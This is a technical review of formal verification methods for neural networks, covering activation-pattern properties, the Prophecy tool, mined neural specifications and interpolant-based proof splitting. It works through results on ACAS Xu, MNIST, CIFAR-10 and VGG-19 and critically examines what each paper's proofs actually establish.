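The statement about all vectors implies the statement about all inputs, because P(x) is always one of those vectors. The converse is not true, as the example shows.

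The stronger statement is often easier to prove, because the solver needs only the suffix. Gopinath and colleagues checked their layer properties for digits this way, and they attribute the short proof times to the smaller network. Such a proof doesn't depend on the prefix, so it would still hold if someone retrained the earlier layers without changing the suffix.

The disadvantage is that a counterexample is hard to interpret. Even if no input produces that exact vector, one might produce a slightly different vector that also violates B. To rule this out, the solver has to analyse the prefix and suffix together, which is the computationally demanding problem that the hidden-layer rule was meant to avoid. Gopinath and colleagues therefore tighten the pattern instead. The tighter pattern may exclude inputs for which the original rule was true, but the solver can keep working on the small network.

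We could also restrict v to a region that excludes most unreachable vectors, such as a box around the activations seen in the data. The proof then covers only inputs whose activations fall inside the box, so we have to show that the activations stay inside it or check this while the network runs.

Even "every input" can be too broad. If the pixel values are unbounded, a solver may return an image with negative brightness, which no camera could produce. Queries about images therefore also need bounds on the input, or their counterexamples may be as meaningless as an unreachable activation vector.

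### Results on ACAS Xu

Gopinath and colleagues applied decision-tree learning to the first five hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, which took about 45 seconds per layer. The trees contained about 45,000 pure patterns. For two of the five advisories, the table shows how many patterns belonged to each and how many data points its best pattern covered.

| Hidden layer | Clear of conflict: patterns | Largest support | Weak left: patterns | Largest support |
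|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 | 1,031 | 265 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 | 734 | 497 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 | 1,906 | 210 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 | 1,185 | 732 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,417 | 776 | 120 |

The best pattern for "clear of conflict" is on layer 5, which fits the idea that later layers group inputs more broadly. But the trend is not steady, since layer 2 does better than layers 3 and 4. For "weak left", layer 5 is the worst of the five layers. Its 776 patterns cover only 3,742 data points, or about five each. The method therefore works much better for "clear of conflict", the most common advisory, than for "weak left", one of the rare advisories that call for a turn.

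Even the best pattern, the one at layer 5, covers at most 44% of the inputs with the advisory "clear of conflict", since the pure patterns for that advisory on layer 3 together cover 249,771 data points.

The tree's pattern needed two refinement steps, after which the solver proved the refined pattern within five minutes. The refined pattern fixed all 50 neurons in the layer, so the proved property is narrower than the learned one and its support is at most 109,417.

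Gopinath and colleagues also broke the layer pattern into input properties by recording the states of all neurons in the earlier layers for data points that satisfied it. This gave 3,600 distinct closed patterns, each describing one convex region of aircraft encounters. Reluplex proved all of them at about a minute each, or up to 60 hours of solver time. Each proof is quick because the network is linear up to layer 5 within the region, and only the 50 neurons of layer 6 can still switch.

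A closed pattern with more than 200 inequalities is precise but too long for an engineer to read, so Gopinath and colleagues fit a box inside the region it defines, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the five inputs. An inequality such as W·x + b ≤ 0 holds everywhere in the box if it holds at the worst corner, where inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. Each neuron therefore gives one linear inequality in the limits, and linear programming can find the box with the largest total width.

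In one of these boxes, the other aircraft is between 39,688 and 60,760 feet away, almost exactly to one side, and flying in the opposite direction. The aircraft's own speed is between 491 and 1,176 feet per second, and the other's is between 242 and 382. The network advises "clear of conflict" for every encounter in the box, which is a statement an aviation expert can judge without knowing anything about neurons.

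The boxes are thin, though. In this one, the bearing of the other aircraft varies by only about one degree. Of the 20 boxes the paper lists, 16 fix the other aircraft's relative heading at −3.14 radians to two decimal places. Covering a useful part of the input space would take a very large number of such boxes.

Another way to simplify a property is to find which inputs it depends on. Gopinath and colleagues took one encounter that satisfied a layer-2 pattern for "clear of conflict" and removed the limits on its inputs one at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver could still prove that the pattern held. They found that when the other aircraft is directly behind at 48,608 feet and on a nearly opposite heading, the network advises "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this property was valid and new to them.

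### Results on handwritten digits

In their 2019 experiments, Gopinath and colleagues used a small digit classifier with ten layers of ten ReLU neurons each. They found 22 input properties using relaxation and eight layer properties using decision trees.

Relaxation took 2.5 hours per property on average. It needs at most 20 solver calls on this network, so the average call took at least seven and a half minutes. The layer proofs took about three minutes each, but they were on a smaller network and didn't require a long series of solver calls.

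Half of the input properties covered 19 images or fewer. For one property of the digit 9, relaxation could not free any neurons, so the pattern fixed all 100 and covered only one image. Six of the eight layer properties covered between 3,075 and 5,333 images each, far more than most of the input properties. The other two covered 19,962 images for the digit 0 and 18,735 for the digit 1. These counts are hard to explain because they are far more than a tenth of the 60,000 training images. The small network may label many other digits as 0 or 1.

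Some checks failed and returned counterexamples. The published ones are subtly changed pictures that keep the shape of the original digit but get a different label from the network. Gradient attacks produce similar pictures, but here the solver only had to stay within an activation pattern, so it found pictures that the network processes much like the original up to some layer. A failed proof is therefore useful for testing if the query included the prefix. A query on the suffix alone returns an activation vector, not a picture.

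A proved property may also guarantee a wrong output, so someone still has to judge whether the output is right. Gopinath and colleagues took a picture of a 1 that the network labels 2, built a closed pattern around it, and fitted a box inside the pattern. Every picture in the box gets the same wrong label, so developers can take new examples of the mistake from the box for retraining.

### The proof procedure in the 2025 tool

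Prophecy, a tool that Gopinath and colleagues describe in a 2025 paper, automates these steps and uses Marabou instead of Reluplex. Its proof procedure differs from the 2019 one in ways that affect what a result means.

For a chosen class, the tool takes the rule with the largest support, which the paper argues is the most likely to pass the check. The most data supports this rule, but it probably also covers a large region, which has more places where a counterexample could exist.

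The tool then computes two boxes from the data points that support the rule. One contains their inputs and is bounded by the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The other contains their activations at the chosen layer. For each rival class, Marabou searches for an input that lies in the input box, produces activations in the activation box, and gives the rival a higher score. Because Marabou models the whole network, from pixels to scores, any counterexample is a real input rather than an activation vector that no input can produce.

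The boxes contain all the supporting data, and the paper calls them over-approximations, but they are smaller than the region the rule describes. For example, the threshold rule "N₁₁ ≥ 1, N₁₂ ≤ 2" in the toy network from the previous section has three supporting inputs, (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), so its input box has x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 0. The input (2, −2) meets the rule's conditions, since N₁₁ is 4 and N₁₂ is 0, but it lies outside the box. The rule happens to be true there, but the tool's proof would not cover it. With images, a new picture falls outside the box if it has even a single speck in a corner where no supporting picture has any ink.

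If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time for some rivals, the tool tries those rivals again with tighter constraints, requiring the layer's activations to equal those of one supporting data point. If this fails, it fixes the input to that data point as well. The paper notes that this last attempt always succeeds, so the procedure is guaranteed to end.

The last attempt succeeds because it only confirms the network's answer on one known input. The attempt before it proves hardly more, because all inputs with exactly those activations get the same scores, which we already know from running the network once. Only the attempt with the full boxes can establish something that a single run would not show, so anyone who gets the result "proved" from this tool should check which attempt succeeded. The 2019 fallback was more informative because it fixed only which neurons were on and let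 their values vary.

The digit classifier in the 2025 paper has two convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. The threshold rule for the digit 5 has a support of 4,332 images. Marabou proved it in 15 seconds, in the first attempt. The proved statement is that, for every picture x inside both boxes and every digit c other than 5,

score₅(x) ≥ score_c(x).

The paper reverses this inequality in the formula and in a line of its pseudocode, although its prose describes the query correctly. The sign is "at least" rather than "greater than" because Marabou searched for a rival with a strictly higher score, so its failure to find one does not rule out a tie.

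This proof is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule nearly restates the answer. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and limits eight of the other nine neurons in its layer to 1,778.3 or less. If the ten neurons are the scores, those eight cannot win. But the rule allows neuron 9 to reach 2,664. Activations of 2,300 for neuron 5 and 2,600 for neuron 9 would satisfy every threshold, and the answer would be 9. The difference between the rule and the proved statement therefore matters in practice even here, because the rule alone does not exclude a 9. The proof must depend on the boxes or on what the earlier layers can produce.

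The on/off rule for the digit 2, which has a support of 917 images, is a harder test. In the first attempt, Marabou proved that none of the digits 4 to 9 can score higher than 2 inside the boxes, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. This partial result is still useful to someone mainly worried, for example, that the network might misclassify a 2 as a 7.

The held-out data cast doubt on the full rule, "these neuron states imply the answer 2". Of the held-out images that match it, 5.34% are not correctly classified 2s. The network either classified these images as another digit or classified an image of another digit as a 2. Any matching image that it classified as another digit disproves the rule without a solver. The proof inside the boxes could still succeed if all such images lie outside them.

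For the same reason, a rule's accuracy figures do not apply to its proof. The digit 5 rule matches 78.18% of the correctly classified 5s in the held-out data, but the share that also lies inside both boxes may be lower. The tool can calculate how much of a data set its proved regions cover, which is more relevant to anyone relying on the guarantee.

A tree can also learn rules for postconditions that the solver cannot check. The training data come with labels, so the tree can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. But no formula gives the right label for a new picture, so the solver can prove "the answer is 5" but not "the answer is right". The same problem arises in the paper's example of a network that predicts a number, the noise of an aircraft wing section. The network's average error is 0.192, and the tree learns rules for when the error is smaller than that. Since no one knows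 the true noise level for every possible input, Gopinath and colleagues instead ask the solver to prove that the output stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs on the supporting data. If that range is wide, the network could satisfy this condition and still be badly wrong on a particular input. NASA states in the documentation for *DNN-Prophecy*, the public version of the tool, that the software cannot assess the accuracy of its own rules and is meant only to help users understand their networks.

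## Patterns that describe a whole class

A decision tree usually gives many rules for one class, and each covers only part of it. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues look for a single pattern that most inputs of a class share. They propose using this pattern as the class's specification instead of small balls around known pictures.

### Why balls around known pictures miss new ones

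Local robustness proofs cover balls of this kind, whose radius ε is the most that any pixel may change on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Geng and colleagues took a test image of a 1 and found that the nearest training image of a 1 was 0.53 away. An attack then changed that training image by only 0.2 and produced an image that the network labels 8. A ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image would also contain this mislabeled image, so even a perfect verifier could not prove the ball safe.

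Distances like this are common because shifting a pen stroke by a pixel or two turns some pixels from black to white. In every digit class, even the two closest images are farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. In their later work on minimal patterns, Geng and colleagues report that balls of radius 0.2 cover no MNIST test images.

### Mining a pattern

To mine a pattern for the digit 1, we choose a share δ above 0.5 and run the network on every training image labelled 1. If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of these images, the pattern fixes it as on. If it is on for at most a share 1 − δ, the pattern fixes it as off. All other neurons stay free. We count activations in every hidden layer, which doesn't require a solver.

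The toy network's table of activations contains three class 1 inputs. N₁₁ and N₂₁ are on for all three, N₂₂ is off for all three, and N₁₂ is on for one. With δ = 1, the mined pattern is "N₁₁ on, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off", and all three inputs match it. With δ = 0.6, the pattern also fixes N₁₂ as off, because it is off for two of the three inputs. This excludes (1, 0), so the pattern covers only the other two.

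Lowering δ therefore fixes more neurons in the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it, including fewer from other classes. The table shows how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the mined patterns.

| δ | 0s that follow the 0 pattern (of 980) | Other digits that follow it | 1s that follow the 1 pattern (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it | All digits that follow their own pattern (of 10,000) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
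|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

The share of images that follow a pattern can be much lower than δ, because δ applies to each neuron separately and an image must match on all of them. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for the digit 0 fixes 751 neurons. If each neuron deviated on 1% of images independently of the others, only about one image in 1,900 would follow the pattern. The actual share is 79%, which means that many neurons must deviate on fewer than 1% of images, or that they deviate on the same unusual images. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is approximate in this respect.

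### Three properties to prove

Mining gives a candidate, and Geng and colleagues define three properties that a solver can check:

- Non-ambiguity: no input follows the patterns of two different classes.
- Pattern alone: the network assigns every input that follows a class's pattern to that class.
- Pattern plus ball: the network assigns every input that follows the pattern and lies within a given ball to that class.

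If the pattern-alone property holds for two classes, non-ambiguity holds for them too, because one input cannot have two different top classes. The reverse is not true, because even if two patterns never overlap, one of them may contain inputs that the network assigns to the wrong class.

Non-ambiguity can be trivial to prove. In the toy network, the class 2 pattern at δ = 1 is "N₁₂ on, N₂₁ off, N₂₂ on". The class 1 pattern requires N₂₁ to be on, so no input can follow both. When two patterns don't directly contradict each other, the solver has to search for an input that follows both.

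The patterns span several layers, so the solver has to analyse the whole network instead of treating a suffix separately. The patterns still make this easier, because the solver never has to split a fixed neuron into cases. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for the digit 1 fixes 745 of the 1,024 neurons in a network with four layers of 256, leaving 279 free.

### What was proved for handwritten digits

The 2022 experiments used two digit classifiers from the 2021 competition, one with four layers and one with six, each layer having 256 neurons. The solver was Marabou, with a limit of ten minutes per query.

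At δ = 1.00, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two digits, an input that followed both digits' patterns, so non-ambiguity failed for every pair. At δ = 0.99, they proved non-ambiguity for every pair. In some pairs the two patterns directly contradicted each other, and they used Marabou to prove the rest.

The paper reports the pattern-alone property for one digit. Marabou proved that the network classifies every image that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 as a 1, for all pixel values between 0 and 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow this pattern, which gives the paper's headline figure of 84%. That is the highest coverage of any digit at this setting; the lowest is 71%, for the digit 8, and the average is 78%. The paper doesn't specify which of the two networks the proof concerns.

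The same experiment shows how much the pattern helps. When Geng and colleagues used only a ball of radius 0.2 around the training image, Marabou found counterexamples for three of the nine rival digits and timed out on the other six. When they added the δ = 1.00 pattern, Marabou proved the property against two rivals, found counterexamples for four and timed out on three. With the δ = 0.99 pattern, it proved the property against all nine.

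Marabou tested the pattern-plus-ball property on seven pictures for which the competition's ball was known to contain a counterexample. With the δ = 0.99 patterns, it proved the property for all seven at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3.

The exception was a picture of a 9 on the four-layer network. Marabou found a picture within 0.3 of it that follows the 9 pattern but scores at least as high for 4 as for 9. The paper does not discuss it, but this counterexample also refutes the pattern-alone property for the digit 9 on that network, because it follows the pattern. The success with the digit 1 therefore doesn't extend to every class, even though all pairs of patterns passed the non-ambiguity check.

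### The tenfold larger bound on CIFAR-10

The paper's other main result is a verifiable bound ten times larger on CIFAR-10, using the pattern-plus-ball property. The network was a small convolutional classifier with 2,568 ReLU neurons. Geng and colleagues again took seven pictures for which an attack had succeeded, and raised the radius from 0.012 to 0.12, or about 31 steps of brightness out of 255. For each picture they checked only one of the nine rival classes, following a benchmark in the competition.

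At δ = 0.90, Marabou proved the property for three of the seven pictures at the larger radius and found counterexamples for the other four. It proved the property for two pictures at δ = 0.95 and for none at δ = 0.99. The network had no patterns at δ = 1.00.

The proof covers only the inputs in the larger ball that follow the pattern, and nobody measured how much of the ball they fill. The paper's claim that the input space is 10³⁰⁷² times bigger refers to the whole ball, which is ten times wider in each of 3,072 dimensions. The paper doesn't report how many CIFAR-10 test images follow the δ = 0.90 patterns. On MNIST, only 8% of test images follow their own digit's pattern at that setting. The result shows that a narrow pattern can exclude nearby counterexamples, but it does not show that a CIFAR-10 pattern can cover most of a class.

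### Removing neurons the proof does not need

Mining fixes every neuron that behaves consistently, whether or not the proof depends on it. Coarsen and its random-batch variant StochCoarsen start from the mined pattern, then free some of its neurons. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues compare both with OptAdvPrune, which relies on attacks.

OptAdvPrune generates misclassified pictures with standard attacks and records which neurons are on in each. Suppose the pattern is "A on, B off, D on" and a misclassified picture turns A on, B off and D off. Only D excludes this picture, so D has to stay in the pattern. If a picture violates the pattern at two neurons, at least one of them has to stay, and the method keeps both. It then removes every neuron whose state matched the pattern in all the misclassified pictures, and uses the solver to check the result. If the check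 fails, further attacks can add more neurons back to the pattern.

The table gives the results for the digit 1 on the four-layer network, with volumes relative to the mined pattern.

| Method | Neurons fixed | Solver calls | Test images of a 1 covered | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining at δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.11% | 1 |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.59% | 10⁶ |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.68% | 10³ |
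| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.51% | 10² |

Coarsen's pattern covers nearly as many 1s as the δ = 1.00 pattern, which covers 99% but fails verification. Using a solver to decide which neurons to free therefore works much better than raising δ, but it is slow. With a limit of five minutes per call, Coarsen's 745 calls can take up to 62 hours, while StochCoarsen's 27 calls take at most 2.25 hours. On the smaller breast cancer network, Coarsen made 102 calls and stopped at 31 neurons, while StochCoarsen made 47 calls and stopped at 42.

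The mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of test images here but 84% in the 2022 paper, and neither paper explains the difference. For six of the seven digits outside the main table, Coarsen's results in the appendix match those for 0, 1 or 4 to the second decimal, which is probably a copying error. The digit 9 is one of the six, so we can't tell from its entry whether a pattern for 9 passes the check on this network. The definition of a successful check also changed between versions. In the 2024 preprint, a pattern passes even if it implies the class only inside a ball, but in the version that Geng and colleagues published in 2025, the pattern must imply the class on its own.

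The volume estimates are less impressive than they seem, because an MNIST picture has 784 dimensions, and a box with that many dimensions becomes a million times larger if each side grows by 1.8%. The rise in test coverage from 70% to 99% is better evidence that minimal patterns generalise.

Geng and colleagues' results cast doubt on their suggestion that minimal patterns reveal which neurons are responsible for a network's robustness. If the proof for the digit 1 needed all of Coarsen's 491 neurons, StochCoarsen's random batches would free about five neurons in 27 calls. They freed 186, so there must be many other sets of neurons that work. On the breast cancer network, OptAdvPrune kept 61 neurons for one class, including only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen kept. The solver proved the property without the other six. As in the toy network, the neurons that stay may depend on the order of the search.

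### Coverage of one aircraft advisory

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so Geng and colleagues could plot part of its input space and measure how much of it a pattern covers. They examined the region where the network advises a weak left turn in head-on encounters whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

| Specification | Share of the weak-left region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
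| Pattern from the three points and their balls | 7.64% |
| Pattern from the three points alone | 10.61% |
| Pattern from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after freeing neurons | 32.43% |

Most of the improvement comes from mining the pattern on data from the whole region. Freeing neurons adds six percentage points. In the published 2025 version, Geng and colleagues report a different result, in which freeing neurons raises coverage from 21.37% to 54.43%. In both versions a large part of the region remains uncovered, even though the region belongs to a single advisory in one type of encounter. Some of it may be impossible for a pattern to cover, because inputs on opposite sides of the boundary with another advisory can activate exactly the same neurons.

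### An unproved experiment on VGG-19

VGG-19 is a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Geng and colleagues mined patterns on its fully connected layers, which have 8,192 neurons, for five classes including box turtles and Labrador retrievers. They used OptAdvPrune to shorten the patterns. No verifier could handle the network, so they proved nothing about the patterns and looked instead for indirect evidence that the patterns were meaningful.

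One test used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a class's score. Masking every neuron outside the class's pattern hardly changed the highlighted areas, while using a different class's pattern highlighted other areas. This suggests that the patterns include neurons that matter for the network's answer, but a misclassified picture could still follow the pattern.

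In another test, they took correctly classified pictures that followed their class's pattern and used two standard attacks to generate 100 misclassified versions of each. None of these versions followed the pattern. However, the attacks were designed only to change the network's answer, and an attacker who knew the pattern could also try to preserve it. OptAdvPrune's patterns should do well on this test because it keeps exactly those neurons that such attacks flip. The patterns are also strict, covering on average only about 40% of their own class's training pictures.

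The coverage figures for VGG-19 are also inconsistent. Shortening a pattern cannot reduce the number of pictures that match it, yet the reported test coverage for the "confectionery" class falls from 33.84% to 23.07%. Either one of these figures is wrong or the shorter pattern did not come from the longer one as the paper describes.

### Can a network's own pattern specify it?

In the 2023 conference version of their original paper, Geng and colleagues call the proved pattern for the digit 1 "a reasonable machine-checkable definition" of that digit. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the pattern implies the network's answer.

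A specification normally comes from outside the system being checked. The rule that an aircraft should turn right when an intruder approaches from the left applies to any collision-avoidance network, and a badly trained one would violate it. A mined pattern applies only to the network it came from, because the same neuron can have a different role in another network. Proving the pattern shows that the network's hidden layers are consistent with its output, but both could be wrong.

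The only outside information is in the labels of the training data. If someone swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout the data and trained a new network, mining would produce a pattern for "7" that most pictures of a 1 follow, and proving that the pattern implies the answer 7 would be no harder than before. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to specify correctness rely on the "data manifold", the distribution of inputs that the network will encounter in operation. Mined patterns are one such attempt. They extend beyond the known pictures by using what the network has learned, so they also reproduce its mistakes.

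The proved region can also contain pictures that are not digits. The proof for the digit 1 covers every combination of pixel values that follows the pattern, whether or not the result looks like handwriting. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that large balls contain "garbage" as well as good images, and they argue that a garbage counterexample can help refine the pattern. But if the network labels a meaningless picture as a 1, that picture is not a counterexample, so it stays inside the proved pattern even though a definition of the digit 1 would have to exclude it.

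According to the paper's table, no image of another digit follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1, which is the one Marabou proved. The most concrete objection comes from a caption in the paper that contradicts the table, saying that a test image labeled 7 follows the verified pattern. The image probably follows only the δ = 1.00 pattern, for which Marabou found counterexamples. The appendix shows a 7 that the network classifies as a 1 at that setting.

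The objection applies beyond this one image, because a proved pattern contains only pictures that the network assigns to the pattern's class. If the network misclassifies one of these pictures, the specification counts the wrong answer as correct, so checking the network against its own pattern can never reveal the mistake.

Geng and colleagues reply that the labels are at fault. They print 28 misclassified test images that follow the pattern of the class the network chose, and argue that a person would often agree with the network's classification. This is plausible for individual images, since some MNIST digits are ambiguous. But they selected the 28 as interesting examples from up to 208 matches at δ = 1.00, and they do not report asking anyone to relabel the images without knowing the network's answer. Even where they are right, a person had to look at the image to decide whether the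 label or the network was correct.

In the 2024 preprint, Geng and colleagues write that any input following a proved pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class". They describe the guarantee more carefully in the 2025 version, writing that such inputs "can be provably classified within the corresponding class", which is what the solver proves.

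## Splitting one proof at a hidden layer

A mined pattern can help to prove a specification that a person has written, though it is a poor substitute for one. Suppose an engineer wants to show that every aircraft encounter in some range A leads to an output that satisfies B. Gopinath and colleagues first find a condition on a hidden layer that implies B, and then try to prove that every input in A satisfies that condition.

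### The composition rule

Call the halfway condition σ (sigma). The rule is:

If A implies σ, and σ implies B, then A implies B.

If an input x satisfies A, then its activations P(x) satisfy σ, so the output N(x) = S(P(x)) satisfies B.

The first half of the proof needs only the prefix, and the second needs only the suffix as long as σ implies B for all activation vectors, including unreachable ones.

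In the toy network from the earlier sections, let A be the square of inputs with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−1, −0.5], and let B be "the answer is class 1". Over this square, x₁ − x₂ lies in [1, 2] and x₁ + x₂ lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so N₁₁ lies in [1, 2] and N₁₂ in [0, 0.5]. The input to N₂₁ is then at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·0.5 = 0.4, and the input to N₂₂ is at most −0.5·1 + 0.1·0.5 = −0.45. Every input in the square therefore satisfies σ = "N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off", which proves the first half. For the second half, when σ holds, y₁ equals N₂₁, which is positive, and y₂ equals −N₂₁, which is negative, so the answer is class 1.

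Because the number of cases doubles with each undecided neuron, splitting a proof can save far more than half the work. At the rate assumed in the background section, a proof with 40 undecided neurons takes up to 35 years, but if 20 of them come before the chosen layer and 20 after it, the two halves together take 35 minutes. The saving is smaller in practice because the first half requires proving a separate statement for each neuron the pattern fixes. The second half also has to cover everything that satisfies σ, which usually includes activation vectors that no input in A produces, so more of the later neurons may be undecided than in the original problem.

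### Interpolants, from strongest to weakest

Logicians call such a σ an interpolant, after the interpolation theorem that William Craig published in 1957. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2025) describes an interpolant in software as an assertion in the middle of a program that the code before it guarantees and the code after it relies on. It may mention only variables that both parts share. In a network, the shared variables are the activations of the chosen layer, because the suffix receives nothing else from the prefix.

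A valid σ exists whenever A implies B. The strongest is the set of activation vectors that inputs in A produce. The weakest is the set of all activation vectors that the suffix maps to an output satisfying B. Every valid σ contains the first set and lies inside the second. If the first set doesn't fit inside the second, some input in A produces an output that violates B, and no σ can work.

At the first layer of the toy network, here are four interpolants for the same A and B, from strongest to weakest:

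- The triangle with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5), where the first number is N₁₁ and the second is N₁₂. These are exactly the activations that the square produces.
- The box with N₁₁ in [1, 2] and N₁₂ in [0, 0.5].
- The difference rule "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ − N₁₁ ≤ 0".
- The condition N₁₂ < 2.5·N₁₁, which holds exactly when the answer is class 1.

None of these is an on/off pattern, and no on/off pattern on this layer would work. The input (1, −0.5) turns N₁₂ on and (0.5, −1) turns it off, so a pattern that covers the whole square can fix only N₁₁. But the input (4, 3), which belongs to class 2, also turns N₁₁ on. A pattern on the next layer does work. So if a search for patterns fails, A may still imply B, and another layer or another kind of condition may be enough to prove it.

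For a ReLU network with linear conditions A and B, the strongest and weakest σ are both finite unions of polyhedra, so we could in principle write them down. Rümmer notes that quantifier elimination, a procedure that removes the variables the two halves don't share, can compute them. But they can be very large. If we cut an ACAS Xu network after the fifth of its six hidden layers, the suffix has only 50 ReLU neurons, but the weakest σ could have up to 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a quadrillion.

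Splitting therefore helps only if some simple σ lies between the extremes, which is more likely when A implies B by a wide margin. When the margin is thin, σ has to follow the boundary closely and may become as complex as the problem it was meant to simplify.

Where σ lies between the extremes also determines which half is harder to prove. Tightening σ makes the second half easier, since fewer activation vectors remain and the states of more neurons are known. But it makes the first half harder, because every input in A has to satisfy more conditions, and the first half is false if any input fails one of them.

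### Building an interpolant piece by piece

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues split proofs for networks whose weights and activations are almost all +1 or −1. Such a network translates exactly into a Boolean formula, and a SAT solver can search for values that make the formula true. The formulas in their experiments had 1.4 million variables on average.

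The method cuts the formula after the network's first block of layers. The first part, called the generator, describes the allowed changes to a picture and the activations they produce. The second part, called the verifier, describes the remaining blocks and adds the condition that the network's answer is wrong. The two parts share only the activations at the cut. In the tested network, the first block has 200 neurons.

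The search then repeats these steps:

1. The solver finds an allowed change to the picture and the activation vector that it produces.
2. The solver checks whether the second part can turn this vector into a wrong answer. If it can, the changed picture is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If it can't, the solver returns a list of the activation values that it used to rule out a wrong answer. Every other vector with those values also leads to the right answer.
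4. The method forbids all such vectors in the generator and returns to step 1. If no vectors are left, the network is robust on that picture.

The list in step 3 is an activation pattern that implies the postcondition, so each round produces a layer property. If only 12 of the 200 values matter, a single round can rule out up to 2¹⁸⁸ vectors. When the search ends in a proof, every allowed picture satisfies at least one of the collected patterns. The statement that at least one of them holds is then an interpolant, even if no single pattern covers all of A.

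Narodytska and colleagues compared this search with a SAT solver working on the whole formula at once. They used 200 pictures from each of three digit datasets, one with rotated digits and one with photographic backgrounds, and allowed 300 seconds per picture. "Solved" means the method either found a counterexample or proved that none exists.

| Pictures | Largest pixel change | Solved, whole formula | Solved, split | Average seconds, whole | Average seconds, split |
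|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 180 | 171 | 77.3 | 34.1 |
| Plain digits | 3 | 187 | 181 | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Plain digits | 5 | 191 | 188 | 79.5 | 36.3 |
| Rotated | 1 | 179 | 197 | 57.4 | 13.5 |
| Rotated | 3 | 193 | 198 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| Rotated | 5 | 196 | 198 | 62.7 | 13.7 |
| With backgrounds | 1 | 191 | 191 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| With backgrounds | 3 | 107 | 119 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| With backgrounds | 5 | 104 | 116 | 48.8 | 47.4 |

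Overall, splitting solved 1,559 of 1,800 problems, 2% more than the 1,528 solved using the whole formula. The split search was usually faster, but each method's average time covers only the pictures it solved. For plain digits, the split search's average therefore leaves out more of the hard cases.

Splitting mostly helped to find counterexamples. For the pictures with backgrounds, where Narodytska and colleagues also counted the proofs, splitting solved 24 more problems, with 2 more proofs (163 against 161) and 22 more counterexamples. This is plausible, because a counterexample can turn up in any round, while a proof has to continue until the generator has no vectors left.

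### Three aircraft proofs

Gopinath and colleagues tried splitting the proofs of three properties of one ACAS Xu network, all with the postcondition "clear of conflict". Property 1 covers intruders at least 55,948 feet away that fly at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. Property 2 covers intruders between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away on a nearly opposite heading, at almost any speed, unless they are roughly straight ahead. Property 3 is similar but covers narrower ranges of distance, bearing and speed.

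For each property, they learned patterns at every layer and chose the one that covered the most known inputs in A. For all three properties, this was the same pattern at layer 5.

| Property | Known inputs in A that the pattern covers | Direct proof | Proof with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 5 minutes for σ implies B, 2 minutes for A implies σ |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour for the covered part, 2 hours 10 minutes for the longest remaining job |
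| 3 | 256 of 441 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes for the covered part, 1 hour 30 minutes for the longest remaining job |

The proof of Property 1 genuinely uses the composition rule. The learned pattern was too loose to prove the second half, so Gopinath and colleagues tightened it until it fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. (The last step of their general procedure would fix all 50, but they report 48 for this proof.) Such a tight pattern could easily have made the first half false, but the solver proved in two minutes that these 48 neurons keep the same state throughout this range of encounters.

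For properties 2 and 3, the pattern missed 31% and 42% of the known inputs in A. A single miss makes "A implies σ" false, so the rule could not apply. Gopinath and colleagues instead divided A into two parts. They broke the part the pattern covered into closed patterns, as in their earlier experiment, and checked in parallel that each one, together with A, implies B. These checks did not use σ, because the loose pattern on layer 5 did not imply B and the tightened one would have covered fewer inputs.

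They then had to prove B for the rest of A. To describe it, they fitted a box inside each closed pattern and cut the space between the boxes into pieces. They then checked each piece separately. The layer pattern helped them choose how to divide A, but the proofs are ordinary case splits on the input and don't use a condition on layer 5 as an intermediate step.

The times for properties 2 and 3 are also hard to compare with the direct proofs. Each direct time is for one run of Reluplex, while the remainder time is only that of the longest of many parallel jobs. Gopinath and colleagues don't report the number of jobs or their total time. If the jobs for property 3 kept all eight of the server's cores busy for 90 minutes, they used 12 hours of processor time, more than twice the five hours of the direct proof. Dividing A into pieces and checking them in parallel might have saved time even without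 a pattern, but Gopinath and colleagues didn't test that.

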